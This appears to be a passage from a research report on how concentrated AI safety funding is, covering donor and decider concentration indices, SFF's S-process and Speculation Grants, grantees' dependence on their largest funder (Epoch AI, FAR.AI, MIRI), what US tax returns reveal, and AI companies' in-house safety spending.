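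Donations of less than 1% of these holdings each year could still change measured concentration. The founders would match the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 if they gave 0.9% of their $112 billion to AI safety each year. The OpenAI Foundation would match it by giving about 0.8% of its $130 billion stake.

### Chuzeville's scenarios

In July 2026, before Anthropic went public, Chuzeville modelled how much of this wealth could reach "strict" AI safety each year. Chuzeville started with the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the Anthropic founders' wealth, then estimated how much the foundation and the founders could sell, how quickly they would give the money away, and what share would go to AI safety. Chuzeville calls the results scenarios, not forecasts.

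In the base case, annual funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when the founders' and the foundation's assets become easier to sell. It then stays nearly flat until 2035, with the founders supplying $3.68 billion a year and the foundation $3.17 billion.

| Scenario | Anthropic's founders together | OpenAI Foundation | Average founder, counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
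| Bear | 61% | 39% | 9% |
| Base | 54% | 46% | 8% |
| Bull | 43% | 57% | 6% |

Chuzeville treats the founders as one source. If separate fortunes counted as separate donors and the founders gave equal amounts, the OpenAI Foundation would be the largest donor in all three scenarios. In the base case, counting the founders separately would alone raise the effective number of donors from 2.0 to 3.9.

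The shares also leave out current donors. If Coefficient Giving kept committing $1 billion a year, it would supply about 13% of the base-case total, with 47% from the founders and 40% from the foundation. Good Ventures would then no longer be the largest donor, but only if recipients could use the money. Chuzeville thinks the field could responsibly spend $0.92 billion in 2028, leaving about $20 billion unspent or directed elsewhere by the end of 2032. That limit may be too low, since Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than that in 2026, though under a broader definition. If the limit is right, a donor's share of the available money could be very different from its share of what grantees receive.

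Some of the model's inputs are already out of date. It values the founders' pool at $78.3 billion. Replacing this with the $112 billion pledge, with everything else unchanged, raises the founders' combined base-case share from 54% to 62%. The model's figure for the foundation's stake may also be too high, at $221.5 billion compared with Olson's $130 billion. Using both the pledge and Olson's figure would raise the founders' share to 74%.

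The assumption about which causes the donors fund matters even more. In the base case, the founders give 4.7% of their pool to AI safety every year and the foundation gives 1.4% of its stake, so the founders' smaller pool produces more funding. No public commitment supports either percentage. If the founders also gave 1.4%, they would supply $1.1 billion a year, and the OpenAI Foundation would account for about three-quarters of the modelled money.

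## Measuring who decides as well as who pays

If Anthropic's seven founders gave separately, a donor index would count seven donors even if they all followed the same adviser. That one person's judgement would determine which AI safety groups got their money, so measuring how concentrated the decisions are requires a separate index.

### A table of donors and deciders

The simplest way to measure both is a table with a row for each donor and a column for each decider, meaning the organisation or person who chose the grants. Each cell shows how much of that donor's money that decider allocated. The row totals give the donors' shares and the column totals give the deciders' shares, and the HHI can be calculated for either group.

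In this invented case, a new donor, Z, joins two existing ones and follows the advice of the larger grantmaker:

| | Grantmaker P | Grantmaker Q | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor X | $80 million | $0 | $80 million |
| Donor Y | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Donor Z (new) | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |
| Total allocated | $130 million | $20 million | $150 million |

Before Z arrived, both indices were 0.68. Z's money lowers the donor index to 0.41, because X's share falls from 80% to 53%. It raises the decider index to 0.77, because P now allocates 87% of the money.

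The two indices can differ much more than this. If one donor gives ten independent people $10 million each to allocate, the donor index is 1 and the decider index is 0.1. If ten donors each give $10 million and all follow one adviser, the donor index is 0.1 and the decider index is 1.

Both extremes occur in practice. SFF had one donor and twelve recommenders in 2025. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that 2,171 people gave $1.5 million that year, about $690 each on average, to its Emerging Challenges Fund, which covers AI and other catastrophic risks. Longview's grantmakers allocated the money. The AI Safety Fund also had many backers and one manager at a time. Its donors stayed the same when the Frontier Model Forum took over from the Meridian Institute as manager in 2025.

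The next table applies the method to forecasts for 2026, in millions of dollars. We assume that Good Ventures supplies all of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, and that Tallinn and Moskovitz give Lightcone Commons the amounts planned in July.

| Donor | Coefficient Giving | SFF | Lightcone Commons | Other grantmakers | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | 1,000 | 29 | 5 | – | 1,034 |
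| Tallinn | – | 34 | 10 | – | 44 |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | – | – | 250 | 250 |
| Everyone else | – | – | 30 | 493 | 523 |
| Total allocated | 1,000 | 63 | 45 | 743 | 1,851 |

Moskovitz and Tuna pay 56% of this total, and Coefficient Giving allocates 54%. If outside donors supplied part of Coefficient Giving's money, the couple's share would fall, but Coefficient Giving would still allocate 54%.

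### How SFF turns opinions into grants

SFF's S-process (the "S" stands for simulation) is the best-documented way of dividing control of one donor's money among several people. It combines software with a series of meetings, and works roughly as follows.

1. The donors, whom SFF calls funders, agree on four to twelve recommenders, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*. In 2025 there were six in the Main Track, three in the Freedom Track and three in the Fairness Track.
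2. Each recommender scores how valuable the next dollar would be to each applicant at every size of grant. For example, a recommender might give group A's first $100,000 a score of 10 and its second $100,000 a 4, and give group B's first $100,000 a 6.
3. The software simulates what each recommender would do with a given budget. With $200,000, the recommender in this example would give $100,000 to each group, because B's first $100,000 scores higher than A's second.
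4. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their scores.
5. The funder scores the recommenders in a similar way, by how valuable it would be to let each one direct the next dollar. These scores determine how much money each recommender controls.
6. The software averages everyone's scores to create a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which gets a budget too.
7. Each applicant's recommended grant is the sum of the amounts from all of these sources. The funder can adjust it or refuse to pay.

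In 2025, for instance, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $2.04 million for the AI Futures Project, with $1.53 million from the Main Track, $361,000 from the Freedom Track and $144,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. But an applicant doesn't need broad support. The Freedom Track supplied 97% of the $1.61 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This fits the stated design, which favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that every recommender likes, according to a summary of SFF's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*.

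Most of the figures needed for both indices are public for the last three main rounds. The 2024 amounts come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* and the 2026 amounts from Manifund.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | Tallinn | Tallinn | Tallinn and Moskovitz |
| Donor HHI | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Main Track's share | 62% | 44% | 21% |
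| Freedom Track's share | 17% | 41% | 49% |
| Fairness Track's share | 12% | 5% | 13% |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender's share | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| HHI of these four shares | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Between 2024 and 2025, the donor index stayed at 1 while much of the influence moved from the Main Track to the Freedom Track. In 2026, the donor index halved, but decisions became only slightly less concentrated by track.

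Decisions may even have become more concentrated among individual recommenders in 2026, because the Freedom Track's three recommenders directed about half of the money. SFF doesn't publish how much each recommender directed, but if the recommenders within each track had equal influence, and all twelve shared the synthetic recommender's part equally, the effective number of deciders fell from 9.6 in 2025 to 8.4 in 2026.

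### Speculation Grants

About 40 people, called Speculators, each have a budget for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) speculation grants. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) gives their typical budget as $400,000 and the average as around $500,000, for a total of about $20 million. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, from when the total was $4 million, explains that individuals choose these grants instead of a committee.

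A Speculator's future budget depends on how the recommenders in the next round judge the Speculator's grants. In SFF's example, a Speculator called Alice has $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant, leaving her $150,000. The recommenders later judge the grant to be worth $33,000, counting each dollar at the value of the round's best dollar. Tallinn has decided to credit Speculators with three times the value of their grants, so Alice gets $99,000 and her new budget is $249,000. If she is also a recommender, the software leaves out her own scores.

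This gives Speculators a reason to predict the recommenders' opinions, so the 40 are less independent than their separate budgets suggest. Alice can still back something the recommenders are likely to dislike, but her budget will probably shrink as a result.

Speculators also have a fairly small effect on the final amounts. SFF subtracts a Speculation Grant from whatever the round later recommends for the same organisation. Speculators had already paid out $6.74 million to the organisations recommended in 2025, and only $0.59 million of that exceeded the final recommendations. The other 91% should be counted under the recommenders, since the Speculators mostly changed when the money arrived.

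Speculators have more influence over who gets considered. SFF guarantees an applicant a place in a round only if a Speculator has approved a grant to it, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had such a grant. But an applicant needs to persuade only one of the 40 Speculators.

### How many people decide

Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, has estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide do serious AI safety grant evaluation. The estimate counts people who assess grants, so it excludes donors and operations staff. It probably also excludes most people who decide on grants part-time, since SFF's recommenders and Speculators, Lightcone Commons' evaluators and Manifund's regrantors fill about 80 places between them, more than the top of Hazell's range.

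For full-time staff alone, the upper end of Hazell's estimate now looks more likely. According to Manifund, by November 2026 Coefficient Giving had 43 grant staff on AI-focused teams and Longview had ten people in its AI programme, a total of 53 at those two funders alone. Manifund's figures for all thirteen funders in its table add up to 140, but they include a share of operations and communications staff, so they don't contradict the estimate.

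A headcount says little about concentration, because some of these people direct far more money than others.

| Deciders | People | Money | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's AI grant staff, 2026 | 43 | $1 billion (forecast) | $23 million |
| SFF recommenders, 2026 main round | 12 | $63 million | $5.3 million |
| Lightcone Commons evaluators, first round | 15 | about $45 million | $3 million |
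| SFF Speculators | about 40 | about $20 million | $0.5 million |
| Manifund regrantors, 2025 | 13 | $2 million | $0.15 million |

The average for Coefficient Giving combines very different amounts. Jake Mendel and Matt MacDermott recommended the grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, and Catherine Brewer and Luke Muehlhauser recommended the $68 million grant to Epoch AI. These two grants total more than SFF's twelve recommenders and Lightcone Commons' fifteen evaluators together expected to direct in their 2026 rounds.

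Relative to the money they control, Manifund's regrantors are the most numerous group of deciders. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each person knows of different opportunities. For 2026 it hoped to raise $5 million and give starting budgets of $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to another 20 people. Those budgets would be about as concentrated as if 25 people each controlled an equal share. Manifund also wants regrantors who work at AI companies to pay for part of their own budgets, which would make them both donors and deciders.

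Measured concentration depends heavily on whether Coefficient Giving counts as one decider or as 43. If each organisation counts as a single decider, the HHI of the 2026 forecast is 0.33, equivalent to three deciders with equal shares. Splitting Coefficient Giving's money equally among its 43 AI grant staff lowers the index to 0.045, equivalent to 22.

The right answer is probably much closer to three. Coefficient Giving reported in September 2026 that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, which gives individual staff more freedom. But the staff share a budget and a strategy, and nobody outside knows how many people give the second approval. If it is usually the same one or two managers, they can block most of the money. The organisation-level index should therefore be the main figure, with the staff-level index as a lower limit.

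### What makes a decision independent

Two columns in the table represent independent decisions only if each decider could have chosen differently without the other's consent or advice. Several common arrangements make this independence doubtful.

A grantmaker's column in the table can make it look freer than it is, because its donor may be able to veto grants. Coefficient Giving wrote in October 2025 that it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures declines, such as some conservative groups working on AI policy. Good Ventures became more open to such groups that month, but it can still refuse. The grants it declines are missing from the table unless another donor pays for them, so the table can't show how much the veto matters.

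Coefficient Giving believes the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, meaning the ones that only just qualify. This suggests that Good Ventures turns down some good proposals, since it would otherwise presumably have funded many of these opportunities already. Refusals don't explain the whole gap, because some grantees specifically need money from someone else. Coefficient Giving also made the estimate while recruiting donors. The percentage of Coefficient Giving's recommendations that Good Ventures turns down would be better evidence, but neither organisation publishes it.

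The row totals already measure donors' power to refuse, since any donor can decline to pay. Adding a column for Good Ventures' veto would count that power twice. But organisers who are neither donors nor recommenders sometimes block grants too. In 2026, the chief executive of Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs SFF's process, said that it had not facilitated some grants that evaluators recommended.

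Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety. It usually advises them on their own giving instead of pooling their money, so they can reject its suggestions. If a donor funds nearly everything it suggests, those gifts should be counted under Coefficient Giving, whoever makes the payment, but a donor who consults several advisers and often disagrees with them should be counted separately. The 2026 table leaves out any influence Coefficient Giving has over gifts made elsewhere, so the 54% may be too low.

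Some donors get advice from more than one organisation. Coefficient Giving, for example, refers donors to Longview's funds and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which it describes as independent of it. When a donor follows such a referral, Longview or the Tactical Opportunities Fund chooses the grantees, so the money should be counted under that organisation, although Coefficient Giving influenced the donor's choice of fund.

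Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes a more flexible arrangement. Funders can read all the applications and almost all the evaluations before committing any money, and can follow evaluators they trust or decide for themselves. Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders let them direct, so the platform's records should show how much each funder delegated to each evaluator, which is the information needed for the table.

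At most 70 people hold the roughly 80 part-time places, because some hold more than one. At least five of SFF's 18 publicly named Speculators are also Lightcone Commons evaluators: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Oliver Habryka, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Zvi Mowshowitz. Soares and Mowshowitz were also SFF recommenders in 2025, and five of that round's nine named recommenders were Speculators. There may be more overlap among anonymous members.

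Other funds also share people. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates grants for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. A measure of decisions by person should put Lundin's allocations through both funds in one column. Zhang's advisory role needs only a note, unless Schmidt Sciences reveals that the board chooses grants.

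When two funders back the same project, they may have made two decisions or only one. In 2023, four Manifund regrantors together gave $143,000 to help start Timaeus. Each had a separate budget and could have refused, so each is credited with part of the grant. If one team chooses the winners of the joint call by the Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic, all of the roughly $10 million should be credited to that team, whichever foundation pays.

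### Testing whether two funders choose alike

Comparing lists of grantees can show whether deciders in separate columns think alike, which the table can't. The simplest measure is the number of grantees that both deciders chose divided by the number that either chose. A second measure accounts for grant size. For each grantee, it takes the percentage of each decider's grant money that went to that grantee and keeps the smaller of the two, then adds these up across all grantees. The result is 0% if the lists have no grantee in common and 100% if both deciders divide their money identically.

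There seems to be no published figure of this kind for two AI safety funders. But SFF's 2025 results let us compare its tracks, because they show how much each track gave to each of the 88 recommended projects.

| Tracks | Funded by both | Funded by either | Overlap by number | Overlap by money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main and Freedom | 46 | 85 | 54% | 32% |
| Main and Fairness | 12 | 69 | 17% | 10% |
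| Freedom and Fairness | 15 | 77 | 19% | 7% |

The Main and Freedom tracks often agreed on whom to fund but much less on the amounts. The Fairness Track chose quite differently, although its overlap was low partly because it funded only 21 projects. Recommenders discussed the applications with each other, which could make their lists more alike than those of separate funders.

These percentages need to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If two funders choose *a* and *b* grantees at random from *N* applicants, they will share about *ab*/*N*. The Main Track funded 60 projects and the Freedom Track 71. If they had chosen at random from the 88 successful projects, they would have shared about 48, slightly more than the actual 46. If they had chosen from 200 applicants, they would have shared about 21. The list of successful projects is therefore not enough to tell whether the tracks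 agreed more than chance would predict. SFF would also need to publish the number of eligible applicants.

Comparing SFF with Coefficient Giving would be more useful. At least four of SFF's 2025 grantees, FAR.AI, RAND, MATS and Timaeus, have also received money from Coefficient Giving. Manifund names three grantees of Astralis, and two of them, the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Simon Institute, were also on SFF's 2025 list. These examples show that funders' grantees overlap, but they are too few to measure how much. A full test would match all of Coefficient Giving's 232 entries for 2025 against SFF's 88, by project name rather than fiscal sponsor.

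Even a high overlap wouldn't prove that one funder copies another, since both could have recognised the same good applicants. It helps to see what happens when one of them leaves an area. After Good Ventures stopped funding the rationality community in 2024, SFF recommended $1.31 million in its 2025 round for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. SFF wasn't following Good Ventures there, but if its recommenders gave more because Good Ventures had left, their decision still depended on what the largest donor did.

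## Measuring dependence from the recipients' accounts

Lewars (2026) argues in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* that the true test of over-concentration is what would happen to a particular group if its main funder left. Across causes, he writes, often no other funder could become the grantee's majority funder. Lewars runs an advisory firm for donors and acknowledges the conflict of interest. A field-wide share doesn't show how dependent a particular group is, so dependence is measured as the fraction of one organisation's income that came from its largest funder.

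### Half of the field's money, 80% of a group's income

Suppose 16 AI safety groups each have a budget of $6.25 million, so the field receives $100 million. The largest donor gives $50 million, split equally among ten of the groups, and other donors supply the rest. The largest donor's share of the field's funding is 50%, but each group it funds gets $5 million from it, or 80% of its budget.

In general, a donor's average share among the groups it funds, weighted by their budgets, is

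*s* / *c*,

where *s* is its field-wide share and *c* is the fraction of the field's money that goes to those groups. Here that is 0.5 / 0.625, or 0.8. The opposite pattern is possible too. If ten donors of equal size each pay for one whole group, no donor has more than 10% of the field, but every group depends completely on one donor.

Todd wrote that groups eligible for Good Ventures' money often get 80% of their funding from it, and called this an extreme degree of centralisation. He didn't list the groups or say how many of them this applied to. The figure is at least compatible with the field-wide estimates. If Good Ventures supplied 55% of all funding and 80% of its grantees' income, those grantees received about 69% of the field's money. Todd guessed that many groups outside Good Ventures' scope could access only about 25% of the available philanthropic capital. Better evidence for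 the 80% figure has to come from the groups' own records.

### Epoch AI's funder list

The best public record is Epoch AI's *Funders*, a month-by-month list of gifts of $70,000 or more that gives the amount of all but one. The table shows their totals in thousands of dollars and counts Open Philanthropy's grants under Coefficient Giving.

| Funder | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to October | Total |
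|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,960 | 7,111 | 4,132 | 8,570 | 26,072 | 47,846 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | – | – | – | – | 646 | 646 |
| Jaan Tallinn | – | – | – | 600 | – | 600 |
| Likith Govindaiah | – | – | – | 400 | – | 400 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, via Manifund | – | – | – | 200 | – | 200 |
| Sentinel Bio | – | – | 80 | 85 | – | 165 |
| Girish Sastry | – | – | – | 100 | – | 100 |
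| Carl Shulman | – | 100 | – | – | – | 100 |
| Total | 1,960 | 7,211 | 4,212 | 9,955 | 26,718 | 50,057 |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 100% | 99% | 98% | 86% | 98% | 96% |
| Herfindahl index | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

When Todd wrote in December 2024, 99% of Epoch's listed money had come from Open Philanthropy, above his figure of 80%. Epoch's funding became more varied in 2025, when five other funders gave $1.39 million, but the October 2026 grant reversed most of that change. Without that grant, Coefficient Giving's share would be 84% for 2026 and 92% for the whole period, and the Herfindahl index for the whole period would be 0.85.

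The October entry is $22.7 million, a third of $68.2 million, so Epoch has apparently listed one year of its three-year renewal. That instalment is nearly as large as the $25.1 million Coefficient Giving had given Epoch over roughly the previous four years. Counting all three instalments would raise the share for the whole period to 98%.

The list omits gifts below $70,000 and gives no amount for one gift, from Schmidt Sciences for a pilot project. These gaps are unlikely to change the result much. Other funders would need to have given another $3.1 million, or about 45 gifts just under the threshold, to lower Coefficient Giving's share to 90%. An earlier version of the list, Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, had a $100,000 threshold and so left out Sentinel Bio's 2024 gift.

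Contract income matters more. Epoch AI does paid work for AI companies, governments and others, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU AI Office, but doesn't publish the amounts. It reports that most of its funding comes from grants and donations. If "most" means barely more than half, Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch's total income could be as low as 48%.

If donors other than Good Ventures supplied a fifth of Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch, Good Ventures' share of Epoch's listed gifts would be about 76%.

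Lewars's question about a replacement can also be put in numbers. Epoch's $22.7 million instalment equals 36% of the total SFF recommended in its 2026 main round and 11% of Longview's forecast AI giving for the year. SFF could cover the instalment only by dropping many of its other grantees. Longview could probably find the money if its clients agreed.

### FAR.AI, MIRI and METR

FAR.AI names five principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* and describes its funding base as diverse, but it doesn't publish how much each gave. Coefficient Giving's two known grants to FAR.AI in 2025 total $35.4 million. SFF recommended $919,000, of which $719,000 was a matching pledge, according to Longterm Wiki. On those figures, Coefficient Giving supplied 97% of the two funders' combined amount.

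The other three supporters were Schmidt Sciences, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and the AI Safety Fund. Together they would have had to give $7.9 million to lower Coefficient Giving's share to 80%. That seems unlikely, since Schmidt Sciences gave about $10 million to the whole field that year and the AI Safety Fund has a little more than $10 million in total.

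Todd lists MIRI among the groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding, which makes it a useful contrast. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) gives enough detail to break down its latest $16.3 million by source.

| Source, December 2025 to early 2026 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10.0 million | 61% |
| An anonymous donor | $2.9 million | 18% |
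| About 350 smaller donors | $1.8 million | 11% |
| SFF, as a match | $1.6 million | 10% |

The Herfindahl index is about 0.42, equivalent to 2.4 equal funders. MIRI attributes the $10 million to Moskovitz himself, not Coefficient Giving. Someone who checked only Coefficient Giving's grant lists could therefore miss that the field's largest donor had just supplied most of MIRI's new money, and conclude that MIRI no longer depended on him.

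One year's income can also be misleading when a group has large reserves. MIRI received such large gifts in 2020 and 2021 that it ran no fundraisers for six years, according to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. In 2024 it spent $6.5 million and received $0.6 million in gifts, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025). A donor who gave all $0.6 million would have covered just 9% of its spending. Reserves are therefore worth reporting beside the funder share. MIRI expected to end 2025 with $10 million if it raised nothing more, enough for 15 months at its median budget projection of $8 million for 2026.

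Lifetime totals avoid the problem of choosing a year, but omitting anonymous donors can distort them. MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits Open Philanthropy with $15.9 million, which is 46% of the roughly $34.6 million listed for donors active in the past five years. The list includes only donors who wanted recognition. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* ranks an anonymous cryptocurrency investor above Open Philanthropy, so that person must have given at least $15.9 million. Adding this amount to the total lowers Open Philanthropy's share to under 32%.

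METR, a nonprofit that studies what the most advanced AI agents can do, seems to have little or no direct funding from Coefficient Giving. METR names more than a dozen funders without giving amounts, and Coefficient Giving isn't among them. The largest gift METR has published is about $17 million, its share of the $38 million announced in METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). But the Audacious Project is a pool of donors, so this figure doesn't show who METR's largest donor is. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which rules out one obvious source of new money if a current funder leaves.

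Press coverage rarely reports the recipient's total income, which is needed to calculate how much of it comes from one donor. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes Redwood Research as running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. This suggests heavy dependence, but we can't calculate the percentage without knowing Redwood's other income.

### What US tax returns reveal

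US charities report their large donors to the IRS on Schedule B of their annual return. A charity that passes the public support test described below can limit the list to donors who gave more than $5,000 and more than 2% of the year's contributions (Schneider Downs, *2014 Form 990 Schedule B Special Rule*). Charities can withhold donors' names from the public, and MIRI's posted return omits the schedule.

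Schedule A is public and includes a test of whether a charity has broad support, which indirectly measures dependence. The charity adds up its support over five years, then counts each donor's gifts only up to 2% of that total. The counted gifts are its "public support", and the charity passes the main test if they make up at least a third of total support. The 2% limit applies to individuals and private foundations but not to governments or publicly supported charities, according to The Tax Adviser's *Public support for not-for-profits*.

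MIRI reported these figures for 2020 to 2024:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gifts counted | $16,327,484 |
| Total support, including investment income | $18,068,990 |
| 2% limit for each donor | $361,380 |
| Gifts above the limit, all donors together | $4,378,600 |
| Public support | $11,948,884 (66.13%) |

The amount above the limit is 24% of MIRI's total support. Each donor who exceeded the limit also gave the 2% below it, so if *k* donors exceeded it, their combined share was 24% plus 2*k*%. At least one donor must have exceeded the limit, so MIRI's large donors together gave at least 26%.

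The 26% is a lower bound on what the large donors gave together, not on what the largest one gave. A single donor could have given all of it, or as many as 33 donors could have exceeded the limit, in which case the largest may have given less than 3%. The 34% that isn't public support includes 10 percentage points of investment and other income, so not all of it came from large donors.

True dependence can be far above the bound, because charities leave "unusual grants" out of both the gifts and the total. MIRI received $15.6 million from an anonymous donor in 2021 but counted no more than $7.6 million in any of the five years, so it must have left that gift out, presumably as an unusual grant. If included, that one person's gift would be 46% of total support. The limit may also not apply to gifts made through donor-advised funds, since the sponsor is normally a publicly supported charity.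 Three of Epoch's listed donors gave this way.

The test also provides a rough check on Todd's figure. A charity that got 80% of its support from a private foundation and the rest from small donors would fail the main test, with public support of 22%. The highest share it could take from that foundation and still pass is about 69%. A group above that level would have to receive some of the money through a publicly supported charity, treat it as an unusual grant, or qualify under a looser test with a 10% minimum. So a group may have a legal reason to look for other donors, regardless of its views on independence.

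A charity that uses accrual accounting reports a multi-year grant at its present value in the year it receives the grant, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025). The five-year window reduces the resulting jump in reported support but doesn't remove it.

Some groups' filings contain almost nothing useful. Epoch's US entity filed only the short Form 990-EZ, signed in November 2025, according to Siviq, a website that reproduces nonprofit filings. Organisations with $200,000 or more in receipts can't use that form, so Epoch's multimillion-dollar grants must have gone through another legal entity in the year the form covers.

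Charities have better data than they publish. Tax990's *How do I need to calculate Part II, Line 5* explains that a charity must keep a list of every donor above the 2% limit, with the amount for each year, but shouldn't file it. A researcher could ask for that list with the names removed.

### How much grantees want from one funder

When a grantee wants only a minority of its money from one source, as many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees do, $1 from another funder can unlock about $1 from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving describes this as an implicit match. The arithmetic depends on the grantee's limit. If a group won't take more than a fraction *c* of its income from one funder, each outside dollar allows that funder to add

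*c* / (1 − *c*)

dollars. A 50% limit gives $1, a 40% limit gives 67 cents, and an 80% limit gives $4. "About $1" therefore implies a limit close to half. One advocacy group that received $3 million from Open Philanthropy for 2025 and 2026 aimed for about 40%.

Coefficient Giving has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors. Matching makes smaller donors more important than their share of a group's income would imply. If the largest donor will provide strictly no more than 50% of a group's funding, a group at that limit that loses $1 million from its other donors also loses $1 million from the largest. Its total loss is $2 million, although its accounts attribute only $1 million of that to the other donors.

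Epoch and FAR.AI are far from a minority share. They may have no such target, or they may have one and be unable to meet it. Coefficient Giving says the need for varied funders is greatest in policy work, where a funder's identity affects a group's influence. For example, a group working on European policy benefits from having European funders. The groups with targets may therefore be mostly policy groups, which are missing from the accounts above.

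### Averaging over organisations

The average share that groups get from their largest funder depends on whether they are weighted equally, to describe the typical organisation, or by budget, to describe the typical dollar of work. The largest funder's share is 96% at Epoch, 97% at FAR.AI and 61% at MIRI, the three groups with usable figures. The equal-weight average is 85%, and weighting by the money counted raises it to 91%. Adding Resolution, which has one funder and a $160 million grant, raises the two averages to 89% and 96%. Annual spending would be a better weight, because a single multi-year grant can otherwise dominate the average.

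Neither average should match the field-wide share. Suppose that in the earlier example, each of the six groups outside the largest donor's portfolio had a different sole donor. The average share of a group's funding that came from its largest funder would then be 87.5%, even though no donor gave more than half of the field's money.

Three or four groups are too few for a reliable average, and they aren't a random sample. Groups that appeal to the public, as MIRI did, have a reason to publish their donors and probably have more of them than most. Announcements of very large grants bias the sample in the opposite direction, because they draw attention to groups like Resolution that have just become dependent on one funder. A better method is to draw organisations at random from the merged grant data and ask each for its total income and the amount from its largest funder, without asking who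 that funder is.

Non-response would still leave wide bounds. If 20 of 50 groups replied and averaged 80%, the average for all 50 could be anywhere from 32% to 92%.

Research on charities' revenue concentration offers only limited help, because it usually calculates the Herfindahl index across types of income, such as gifts, fees and investments, instead of across individual funders. Tax returns make this version easy to compute, but it doesn't measure dependence on particular funders. A charity with one donor and a charity with a thousand donors both score 1 if all their income is gifts. In 2024, MIRI was mostly funded by what a few large donors had given years earlier, but its income that year was 39% gifts, 58% investment income and 3% other revenue. This gives an index of 0.49, roughly the same as for a charity with two equal sources of support.

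## Adding AI companies' own safety spending

AI companies pay their own staff to work on safety, and that money doesn't appear in grant lists or recipients' accounts. Including it could change which funder is the largest. A rough calculation, explained below, suggests that Anthropic probably used $270–360 million worth of computing on safety research in the first half of 2026. That is close to the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reported committing in all of 2025.

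In-house safety spending is the hardest item to count because it is an unlabelled part of a company's salaries and computing bills, and the company decides which part to call safety. Grants are easier to count because each has an amount, a date and a recipient.

The standard method multiplies the number of safety staff by the cost of employing each one, then adds the computing they use.

### The 2023 estimate

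In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese estimated what the safety teams at four companies would each cost if they were nonprofits like Redwood Research or MIRI. Payroll taxes, insurance and pensions add about 30% to a salary, and offices, travel and computing add more. MIRI's total expenses were 1.6 times its wages and Redwood's were 3.3 times, so he used twice the salary as a rule of thumb for the total cost per employee.

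| Company | Safety staff | Median salary | Cost per person | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
| Conjecture, a small start-up | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |
| All four | | | | $32 million (range $19–54 million) |

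The staff numbers and salaries are McAleese's estimates, not company figures. His cost for Anthropic is also less than $720,000, which is twice the salary.

The overall range of $19–54 million is narrower than the sum of the four rows, about $12–73 million, because his model varies each company separately, so a high value for one tends to offset a low value for another. But if doubling the salary is wrong, it is probably wrong in the same direction for all four companies, which makes the overall range too narrow.

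Adding $32 million, the top of the range for Anthropic's safety spending, to the philanthropic total for 2023 lowers Open Philanthropy's share from 57% to 41%. Open Philanthropy was still the largest funder, at $46 million.

### What Anthropic's computing figures imply

McAleese thought his estimate was probably too low, because companies like OpenAI spend much more on computing than nonprofits do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, supports him with figures on how the company divides its computing. Safety work took about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

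Converting that percentage into dollars for 2025 requires two more numbers. The first is Anthropic's total computing bill. The company spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Fourfold annual growth from 2023 gives $6.9 billion for 2025. Working backwards from 2026 at the same rate gives $6.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on which months of 2026 are used as the starting point. About $7 billion is a reasonable middle value.

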